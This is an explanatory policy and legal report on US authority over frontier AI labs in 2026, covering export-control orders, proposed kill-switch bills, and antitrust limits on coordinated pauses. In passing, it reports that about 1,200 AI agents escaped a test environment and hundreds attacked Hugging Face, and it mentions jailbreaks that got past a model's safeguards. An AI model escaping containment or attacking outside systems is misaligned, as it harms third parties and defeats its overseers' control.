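# Who Sets and Enforces Frontier AI Standards in the United States: Agencies, Legislators and Labs

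## The actors and their legal powers

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies known as frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build them in the United States. As of early December 2026, no federal statute sets a safety standard for these models, and the labs write most of their own safety rules. Federal agencies, Congress, the states and the courts each hold some legal power over the labs, mostly under laws written for other purposes.

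Suppose a lab's new model fails a safety test because a tester uses prompts to get past its safeguards, and it writes working code for breaking into a computer network. Who can order the lab to stop, and who can fine it? If rival labs with similar models would also stop, but only if everyone did, who can let them make that agreement?

No federal official has a power designed to stop a dangerous model, although the Commerce Department used an export law to stop two models in June 2026. A lab can be fined only for breaching an existing duty, and failing a test is rarely a breach in itself. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the new state laws require transparency plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, safety audits. A lab that failed a test but met those duties might owe nothing. An agreement among rival labs could violate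 antitrust law, and only Congress can waive that law or authorize someone else to waive it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for such a waiver in September 2026 so that labs could discuss slowing down together.

### Setting, enforcing and exempting

Setting a standard means deciding what a lab must test for and what result counts as failure. Enforcing it means imposing consequences for failure through an order, a fine or a lawsuit. Granting an exemption means declaring that some conduct will not violate a law that would otherwise forbid it. People who call for the government to intervene often have only one of these powers in mind, and the official who holds that power usually lacks the other two.

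In June, the government took enforcement action against Anthropic without a standard to enforce. On Friday 12 June, it sent the company a letter ordering it to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government believed that someone had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safety controls. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too, as Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export-control powers against a particular frontier model.

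The government published neither the letter nor its legal basis. Writers at Just Security thought the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, because Commerce runs most of its controls on civilian goods with military uses under that statute. An essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether the export rules cover a model that customers query but that stays on the company's own servers. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the letter "standardless". That seems the more basic complaint, because the letter did not specify how much jailbreak resistance would be enough.

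CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a small Commerce Department body that tests frontier models by agreement with the labs but has no authority to restrict them. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that CAISI review models and that the export-control bureau restrict a model only on a written CAISI finding. The Atlantic Council concedes that labs may stop sharing information with CAISI once that information can be used against them. The reform could therefore weaken the testing it relies on, at least while testing depends on the labs' consent.

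Two bills would give federal agencies the power to stop a model, which they now lack. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power, with penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. This second bill would not cover the failed test above, because a covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

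An official can grant exemptions only from the law that he or she administers. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" from the restriction, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). More than 100 US companies and federal agencies could then use Mythos again, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Commerce could grant this exemption because it had imposed the restriction. It could not have exempted the same companies from the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, and the president could not have done so by signing a document with them. When six companies promised in the White House Accord of September 2026 to meet regularly to establish standards, Crowell & Moring warned that the meetings might raise antitrust concerns.

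### Which instruments bind whom

A federal statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that two-thirds of each house pass over a veto. It binds everyone it covers, including labs, agencies and the president. State legislatures also pass statutes, which apply to conduct within the state's jurisdiction.

An agency rule, or regulation, also has the force of law against private companies, but only within the limits of a statute that gave the agency power to write it. As Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of ways to restrict dangerous AI research, "Authority must flow from Congress." A full licensing system covering AI hardware, model training and model release would likely need substantial new legislation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024). An agency can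 also issue an order to a single company, as Commerce did in June, and the order is binding if the agency's statute authorizes it.

Guidance is weaker. Agencies use it to explain how they read the law or plan to use their discretion. It does not bind companies, but lawyers study it to help predict whom an agency will sue. One example is the business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a plan that a company has described to it.

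The president uses executive orders to instruct federal agencies. An order needs a basis in the Constitution or a statute, and orders usually open by citing both, as in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in the Federal Register. An order binds officials, and the next president can revoke it. It affects companies only through what agencies do with powers they already have. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but only in correspondence, communications and "non-statutory documents". An order cannot change the definition of artificial intelligence in the US Code, so he told officials to draft language for Congress.

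Companies also cannot rely much on an executive order. The order of 2 June 2026 on testing frontier models ruled out any mandatory licence or clearance before release, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*. Ten days later, the Commerce letter imposed a licence requirement on two named models. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, calls this the regime the order had disclaimed.

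Finally, a voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make. The commitment alone is not enforceable in court, but breaking it may still violate another law, such as the federal ban on deceiving consumers.

### The actors

The president directs the executive branch and signs or vetoes bills. The federal agencies he controls are also a very large customer for AI companies. In February 2026 Trump ordered those agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to R Street, no US company had received that label before.

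Within the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls and CAISI tests models. CAISI has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director. According to two former government officials cited by the AP in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

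The Justice Department's Antitrust Division enforces the Sherman Act and can bring criminal charges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shares civil antitrust enforcement with the division and also pursues companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October to coordinate federal AI policy, so he helps run the president's policy towards labs that his agency may have to investigate.

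Congress writes the statutes, and its committees decide which bills move and whom to summon. Several committees have jurisdiction over AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own authority, according to a Semafor report that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

States also pass laws, and their attorneys general bring lawsuits. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury notes, but Congress can override state law, which is called preemption. When someone brings a case, courts decide what these laws mean and can block an agency that exceeds its powers. Anthropic, for example, has challenged the Pentagon's label in a federal appeals court.

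The labs hold the models and most of the test results, and they make the first decision about release. Outside evaluators are private groups that test models or check a lab's safety practices. They depend on the labs' permission. The AP reported that the companies can limit the evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

Of these actors, only Congress can both write a national safety standard for the labs and lift federal antitrust law on its own authority.

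| Actor | Source of authority | Set a standard? | Enforce? | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | Constitution; powers delegated by statute | For federal agencies and their purchases | Through agencies | Only where a statute gives the power |
| Commerce Department (export controls) | Export Control Reform Act | Export rules only | Yes: licences, orders, penalties | From its own controls only |
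| CAISI | Commerce Department; agreements with labs | Voluntary standards only | No | No |
| Antitrust Division | Sherman Act and related statutes | Guidance only | Yes, civil and criminal | No; it can state that it does not intend to sue |
| FTC | Federal Trade Commission Act | Rules within that Act | Yes, civil | No |
| Congress | Constitution | Yes, by statute | Not directly; it has subpoenas, hearings and budgets | Yes |
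| States | State constitutions and statutes | Yes, unless federal law displaces theirs | Yes, mainly through attorneys general | From state law; from federal antitrust law only for some conduct that a state authorises and supervises |
| Courts | Constitution; statutes | Only indirectly, through rulings | Yes, when someone sues | No; they decide how far an exemption reaches |
| Labs | Company policy; contracts | For themselves | Against themselves and their customers | No |
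| Outside evaluators | Mostly contracts with labs | They can propose tests | No | No |

### The events of 2026

- **February:** Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.
- **2 June:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on voluntary testing of frontier models.
- **4 June:** Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, release a draft "Great American AI Act", described in Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?*; the FRONTIER Act grows out of it.
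- **12 June:** The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- **26 June:** Commerce exempts trusted partners from that order.
- **30 June:** Anthropic announces that Commerce has lifted the controls; access returns by the next day.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses that an agent built on its models breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform.
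- **23 July:** Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduce the AI Kill Switch Act.
- **August:** The administration finalises its voluntary testing framework but keeps it from the public, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*; it was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions*.
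- **September:** Amodei asks for an antitrust waiver.
- **29 September:** Trump and executives of six companies sign the White House Accord.
- **4 October:** Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force.
- **By 26 October:** Private plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over labs' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.
- **3 November:** Democrats win both houses of Congress in the midterm elections.
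- **3 January 2027:** The new Congress, the 120th, convenes.

CBS News projected on 3 December that Democrats will hold 260 House seats and Republicans 173 (*After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset*). Runoffs in Louisiana on 12 December will decide the last two of the 435 seats (AP, *Demócrata Jake Johnson gana distrito de Cámara de Representantes federal en Minnesota*). The Senate split is 56 to 44 in the Democrats' favor, counting two independents who sit with them (Outlook India, *A Third Impeachment?*).

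Even with these big majorities, Democrats cannot legislate alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic, so at least four Republicans would have to join them, as The Rio Times points out in *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers*. Trump can veto any bill that passes. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House, including 30 Republicans (fewer if Democrats win in Louisiana), and 67 in the Senate, including 11 Republicans. The outgoing Congress can still pass laws until 3 January, and Lieu wants it to pass the AI Kill Switch Act.

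## Why rival labs cannot safely agree among themselves to slow down

Labs that want to slow down without waiting for Congress could try to agree to it among themselves. Dario Amodei proposed something close to this on 12 September 2026, in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the law firm Holland & Knight, one of his two reasons was that AI systems now help to build their own successors, so new generations arrive too fast for safety research to keep up. The other was that in July about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face.

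### What Amodei asked for

Amodei's plan has three steps. In the first, each lab would give outside evaluators, such as the testing group METR, about as much access as an employee has. He compared them to the federal supervisors who work inside large banks. A lab can do this alone, and Anthropic promised to do so whatever its rivals did.

The second step needs competing labs in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on development. For example, they might agree that once a model can break into software at a certain success rate, its developer must not train it further or release it until the developer has shown that it passes certain alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Labs could also cap the computing power used in training, or limit the use of AI to improve AI. In each case, rivals would be deciding together how fast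 their products may improve.

The third step would involve other governments, including undemocratic ones, and require international inspections. Diplomats would have to do most of that work, and antitrust law is a small part of the difficulty.

Amodei saw the legal problem with the second step. He wrote that the government need not take part in the labs' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. A waiver for conversations is narrower than a waiver for agreements, and antitrust law does not forbid competitors to talk. But if the labs discuss how fast to go and then all slow down, a jury may conclude that they made a deal, and a cautious lawyer would cancel the meeting to avoid that risk.

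Amodei would have preferred a law. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile commentary in The American Conservative, quotes him as calling regulation of all US frontier labs "the most effective method of pacing", because it would also cover labs that refuse to cooperate.

### Proving an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts read this as banning only unreasonable restraints, because almost any contract restrains someone.

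A plaintiff first has to prove that at least two companies agreed on something. A lab that slows down by itself does not violate section 1, however much its customers lose. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July break-in and needed no waiver. A rival that sees such a pause and decides to pause too also acts lawfully. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint against telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because the complaint described similar behaviour but no facts that suggested an agreement.

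Companies can make a deal without signing anything. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They have no leaked emails or minutes, but they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", as Stan reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Two days after the essay, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not wait for an exemption. A day later, his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

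The plaintiffs also use the waiver request against the labs. They argue that the labs, by asking whether coordination was lawful, showed that they knew they were coordinating. This seems unfair to a company that asks permission before it acts. A bigger gap in the case is that labs can agree the industry ought to slow down without agreeing to do so. A court will probably want to know which lab held back which model because a rival had promised to do the same.

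Speaking in public gives a lab little protection from antitrust law. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of using a conference call with investors to invite its main rival to collude. Valassis settled. The FTC brought the case under the FTC Act, which can apply to an invitation even if nobody accepts it.

### Per se rule or rule of reason

Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, the court chooses a test. Under one test, the rule of reason, it weighs the agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The Supreme Court set out the modern steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first show a substantial harm to competition, and the defendant must then show a benefit to competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendant could have achieved that benefit in a less restrictive way.

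Under the per se rule, a court condemns an agreement without hearing arguments that might justify it. Judges apply the rule to types of agreement that almost always do harm, such as fixing prices, rigging bids, dividing up markets and restricting output. A lab judged under this rule could not present its safety evidence as a defence, however good it was.

A coordinated pause, in which competing labs agree to stop developing and releasing products for a while, has the same form as an output restriction, an agreement among competitors to make or sell less. Such an agreement leaves customers with fewer products to choose from, and they cannot avoid this by switching to a rival that is also part of the agreement. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers a coordinated pause the type of safety cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

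The main precedent is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The NCAA, which runs college sports, limited how many football games a college could show on television. The Supreme Court wrote that courts usually condemn limits on output per se "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". But it judged the NCAA under the rule of reason instead, because college football cannot exist unless competing colleges agree on some things, such as the size of the field and the number of players. The NCAA still lost, because colleges could play football without a limit on broadcasts.

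Labs have a weaker claim to the NCAA's exception than the NCAA did, because a lab can build and sell a model without any agreement with its rivals. They could also argue that judges hesitate to apply the per se rule to an arrangement they have little experience with, a point Felstead (2025) takes from the same case in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Judges have had little experience with AI pauses, but a pause could look to them like an agreement among competitors to sell less, which courts have dealt with for more than a century.

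### Safety as a justification

If the labs persuaded a judge to use the rule of reason, they would argue that the pause prevents disasters. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

The society's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against each other on price. Its lawyers argued that low bids would lead to cheap engineering and so to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this argument without examining whether it was true, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided, in passing that law, that competition is good for the public. A defendant may argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition is dangerous. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Court again refused to relax the Sherman Act for an organisation that claimed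 to serve a worthy social purpose.

Amodei's case for pacing is close to the engineers' argument, because competition is the usual explanation for why labs move too fast. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes an economic model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn that supports this explanation. In the model, as more firms join the race, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety. Findings like this might persuade Congress to act, but in court they could hurt the labs by confirming that their objection is to competition itself.

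Felstead leaves some room for a different result. The engineers worried about unsafe buildings, whereas a failure of frontier AI could be catastrophic and mostly harm people who never bought the product. A judge might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause that follows a failed test. But no court has ruled that way, and judges have reason to be wary. One antitrust expert surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Large labs would also have something to gain. The American Conservative argues that Amodei's plan would protect companies like Anthropic from newcomers who cannot afford to comply.

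### What a losing lab would pay

Private plaintiffs who win a federal antitrust case receive three times their losses, plus their lawyers' fees. Most people would not sue on their own over a slightly worse chatbot, but in a class action a few named plaintiffs sue for everyone in the same position. The *Buist* plaintiffs want to represent every paid US subscriber to the four services. They say slower progress makes a subscription less valuable, and they ask for an injunction as well as damages.

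If a jury found that 10 million subscribers had each lost $2 a month for a year, the loss would be $240 million and the award $720 million. Each defendant would be liable for the whole sum, so a lab that played a small part could have to pay for the others. But the plaintiffs would struggle to prove such a loss, because they would have to show how good the models would have been without the agreement and what the difference was worth to a customer.

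State attorneys general can also sue, under federal antitrust law on behalf of their residents or under their own state's antitrust law, even if the Justice Department decides not to. The department can also prosecute violations of section 1 as crimes, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and prison terms of up to ten years for individuals. It normally does so for secret price-fixing and similar schemes, so it would be unlikely to prosecute labs over an openly announced safety pause.

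A lab might win all of these cases, but its general counsel would first have to accept years of litigation. Felstead points out that this deters cooperation that courts would eventually allow.

### One failed test, handled three ways

The legal risk depends heavily on how labs design the pause. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out the best-known design. When a frontier model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models. Other developers hear of the failure and pause work on their own similar models. The developers then investigate the danger, add safeguards, and resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

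The model in the previous section wrote working code for breaking into a computer network. In this example, its developer is Lab A, and Labs B and C have models nearly as capable.

**Each lab pauses alone.** Lab A announces the failure and stops work. Labs B and C read the announcement, feel some public pressure and decide for themselves whether to stop too. The labs have made no agreement, so there is little antitrust risk, but Felstead doubts that this approach would achieve much. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

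The Chicago model gives a little more reason for hope. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too. Evaluators inside the lab, as in Amodei's first step, could make such a commitment believable without a contract between labs. The lab would have to word the commitment carefully, because a plaintiff could read a conditional promise as an offer. Anthropic made a conditional statement of this kind in June, when it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. OpenAI's charter raises a similar problem by promising that OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but assisting a rival would require the rival's agreement.

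**The labs share an auditor.** Labs A, B and C sign nothing with each other, but each hires the same auditor and promises to pause if its own model fails or the auditor reports that another lab's model has. Lab A's model fails, the auditor tells the others, and they stop work.

The first half of that promise is harmless, since a company may let an inspector halt its own production. The second half is a problem because it makes Lab B stop when Lab A fails, and Lab B would hardly accept that term unless it expected Lab C to accept it too. Courts have found agreements among competitors in similar arrangements. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), several toy makers each promised the retailer to restrict what they sold to discount warehouse clubs, on the understanding that their rivals would too. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had agreed among themselves. Felstead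 says only that the labs would have an arguable case for the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and the tests left it no discretion.

**The labs sign a pausing agreement.** The three labs hire someone to run the tests and promise in a contract to notify each other of failures and to pause until a model meets the safety thresholds. Lab A's failure now obliges Labs B and C to stop. This version carries the greatest risk because a plaintiff no longer has to prove an agreement. The labs have promised in writing to supply less.

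The features that make a pause work also make it look like a cartel. Lab B will not stop unless it can check that Lab C has stopped, and it will want Lab C to be penalized if it cheats. Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes. Once labs have agreed on those terms, a plaintiff's lawyer can quote them in an antitrust complaint. The auditor's records would show that Lab B stopped work on the day it heard of Lab A's failure, and a penalty notice to Lab C would show that the pause was not a free choice.

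Courts might not enforce the penalties for breaking an agreement to pause. In *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a company can defend itself against a breach-of-contract claim by showing that the promise violated antitrust law. A lab that broke the agreement could therefore argue that it was illegal.

Alaga and Schuett also describe a fourth version, in which the law requires the tests and the pauses. This would largely remove the antitrust problem, because labs that obey a statute are not conspiring.

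### The case for going ahead without a waiver

Many antitrust lawyers think the labs exaggerate the problem. The doctrine of ancillary restraints best supports their view. A restraint is ancillary if it is part of a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary to it, and courts judge such restraints under the rule of reason. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), for example, two retailers agreed to build stores side by side and not to sell each other's main products. Neither would have invested in the site without that promise. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the rule of reason is the norm when cooperation "contributes to productivity through integration of efforts".

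Labs could use the same reasoning. Suppose that Labs A and B form a joint team to test their unreleased models for hacking ability, and each promises not to release its model until the team has finished. The promise delays two products, but it makes the joint tests possible, since neither lab would want to share its methods with a rival that might launch halfway through. However, the defence covers only what the project needs, which here could be a delay of a few weeks for two models. A six-month halt to all frontier training would need a much larger project to justify it, and if the labs agreed only to stop, the defence would not apply because the restraint would not be ancillary to any joint project.

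The labs could also argue, more boldly, that preventing a catastrophe raises output. If an AI disaster would kill customers or destroy their trust, a short pause could lead to more AI products over the long run. This is a clever answer to *Professional Engineers* because it presents safety as a way to increase output, which antitrust law already counts as a benefit.

This argument is hard to prove, though. The labs would have to show that a disaster was likely enough, and the pause effective enough, to outweigh the certain loss of output now. The engineers could have made a similar argument, since building collapses also reduce demand for engineers' work. A plaintiff could also reply that each lab was free to pause on its own. The labs would have to answer that no lab will pause while its rivals keep going, so they would again be blaming competition.

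OpenAI's Altman wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work on giving the public confidence in AI safety (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). Several outsiders agree that labs can already do a good deal. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. Most of the experts in the Chamber of Commerce survey opposed an exemption, and several thought the rule of reason could handle genuine safety cooperation. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the labs' request a ruse.

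Felstead agrees with much of this and thinks courts would probably uphold most joint safety work, including shared incident reports and tests of each other's models, but he warns about the pause. Altman's statement does not contradict that warning, because a lab can begin safety talks without a waiver and still need one before it agrees with rivals on when to release a model.

### Threat reports, test methods and release dates

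The antitrust risk therefore depends largely on what the labs discuss. Sharing information about threats is the easiest case. If Lab A discovers a new way to jailbreak models and warns its rivals, they can fix their own products without any lab losing sales. Federal antitrust agencies took a similar view of cybersecurity warnings in 2014. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the agencies' reasoning does not necessarily extend to agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. A warning can also reveal too much. Rivals need to know how the jailbreak works, but not that Lab A found it in a model due out in March.

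Agreeing on test methods is riskier but often useful. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Common tests can help customers compare products. The Mercatus Center has urged the federal agencies to treat coordination on standards and safety testing as often good for competition. Problems arise when labs also agree on a pass mark and on what happens to a model that misses it. *The "Safety" Cartel*, published in the newsletter aicentral, points out that a lab that helps set the pass mark also influences when a competitor's model can reach the market.

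In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to shield makers of steel electrical conduit from antitrust liability after they packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Court accepted that private safety standards can help competition when experts set them through a fair process. Labs would face less antitrust risk if they published a common test and let each company decide how to respond to its score.

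An agreement on release dates is the hardest kind to defend. A lab does not need to know a rival's launch date to fix a flaw in its own model. Unless the agreement serves a larger joint project, it does little except stop each lab from getting ahead of the others.

Companies that meet to discuss technical matters can slide into illegal agreements without much noticing, as European carmakers did. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust with AdBlue, a fluid that breaks down harmful nitrogen oxides. Between 2009 and 2014 they also agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and the distance a car should travel between refills. This let them avoid competing to clean exhaust better than EU law required, although they had the technology to do it. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler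 escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. It was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for holding back technical development, with no price-fixing involved. The Commission did not object to the companies designing a standard filler neck for the tank, discussing quality standards for the fluid or developing dosing software together.

American labs face US law, and their lawyers would also argue that a pause is meant to make models safer, whereas the carmakers conspired to make a worse product. That difference is real but may not settle the matter. A pause would also leave customers with less capable models than competition would have given them, and the customers who are suing say that this is what they paid for. Companies that agree to do more than the law requires can also face government investigation. In 2019 the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation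 into Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the Trump administration was planning. The department closed the investigation in February 2020 without bringing a case.

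## What antitrust agencies can promise under existing law

Labs cannot remove the antitrust risk by drafting a better contract. Companies cannot contract out of a statute like the Sherman Act, and the customers who might sue would not be parties to the contract. Labs that want protection before they act have to get it from the government.

Informal approval from an official does not give companies antitrust immunity. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus gasoline to keep prices from falling, and they argued that federal officials had known of the scheme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because Congress had set a procedure for obtaining immunity and the companies had not used it.

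A formal promise not to sue gives more protection, but it binds only the agency that makes it. The Justice Department settled its monopoly case against the concert company Live Nation in 2026. A group of states continued with their case, and in April a jury found that the company had broken the law, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Private plaintiffs can also sue when a federal agency has decided not to.

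### General guidance

The weakest protection is general guidance. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaborations among competitors, with "safety zones" for projects they would normally not challenge. One zone covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. Another covered joint research, as long as at least three independent rivals could do similar work.

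The agencies withdrew these guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. aicentral reported that Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, said the withdrawal "left millions of businesses in the dark". But the guidelines would not have protected a pacing agreement, because their safety zones excluded any agreement that courts treat as per se illegal.

In early 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and the comment period closed in May. They were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The International Center for Law & Economics proposed a safety zone for joint research by companies with a combined market share of up to 25%, which the leading labs would probably exceed. Felstead notes that several other commenters asked for protection for safety work among AI labs.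 He wants the new guidelines to explain when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason.

This would tell labs what federal enforcers think, but a judge could disagree. Mondaq notes that guidance can still persuade courts in private and state lawsuits. The agencies may also have less discretion than Felstead hopes. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey says *Professional Engineers* arguably bars them from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. If so, they could not promise to accept safety as justifying a pause, but they could still explain which safety projects they consider harmless to competition.

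The two agencies have already done this for cybersecurity, stating in April 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Such information is usually technical, for example a pattern that identifies malware, and reveals little about a company's prices or plans. The agencies relied partly on a 2000 Justice Department letter that had cleared a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute, an energy research group, to exchange cyber threat information.

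The same reasoning would cover a warning about a jailbreak, but not a promise to stop training until every lab had fixed it. The 2014 statement is also only guidance. In 2015 Congress passed a statutory exemption for sharing cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, but the exemption was temporary and lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress renewed it.

### What officials said in autumn 2026

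Stanley Woodward, the Associate Attorney General, also heads the Antitrust Division. On 17 September, five days after Amodei's essay, he said that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 statement to deal with AI. He added that any frontier lab with a concern could have a meeting, but that none had asked for one, according to the Argentine outlet Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. On 7 October, however, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

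Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, sees no need for an exemption. He said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products", and that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. This is a good answer to a lab that wants to share threat reports, but a weaker one to Amodei, who worries that a careful lab will lose ground to a less careful one.

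Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, wrote in September that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". She was referring to laws that let officials charge companies over dangerous or defective products, as Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* makes clear. In a radio interview, WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), she added the laws against hacking and deceptive practices. People sometimes cite her statement as a comment on the waiver, but she was not explaining what rival labs may agree to do. Vigorous enforcement of the laws she named might give each lab a reason to slow down alone, which would reduce the need for an agreement.

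Ferguson was the most hostile. On 15 September he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He stressed that this was his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. His opinion still matters because any new joint guidance would need the FTC's agreement as well as Woodward's.

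The agencies do not appear to have issued any guidance since. In March, Woodward's predecessor, Omeed Assefi, had called for "clear, stable guidance" on collaborations (Eichelberger, 2026, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*). On 17 November, the experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce still said they would like to see guidance.

### Letters about a particular plan

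A lab can describe its own plan to the Antitrust Division and ask for a business review letter without waiting for general guidance. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Many of the experts in the Chamber of Commerce survey preferred this route to an exemption, though one asked for "prompt (!)" answers and another doubted that today's agencies would handle the job well.

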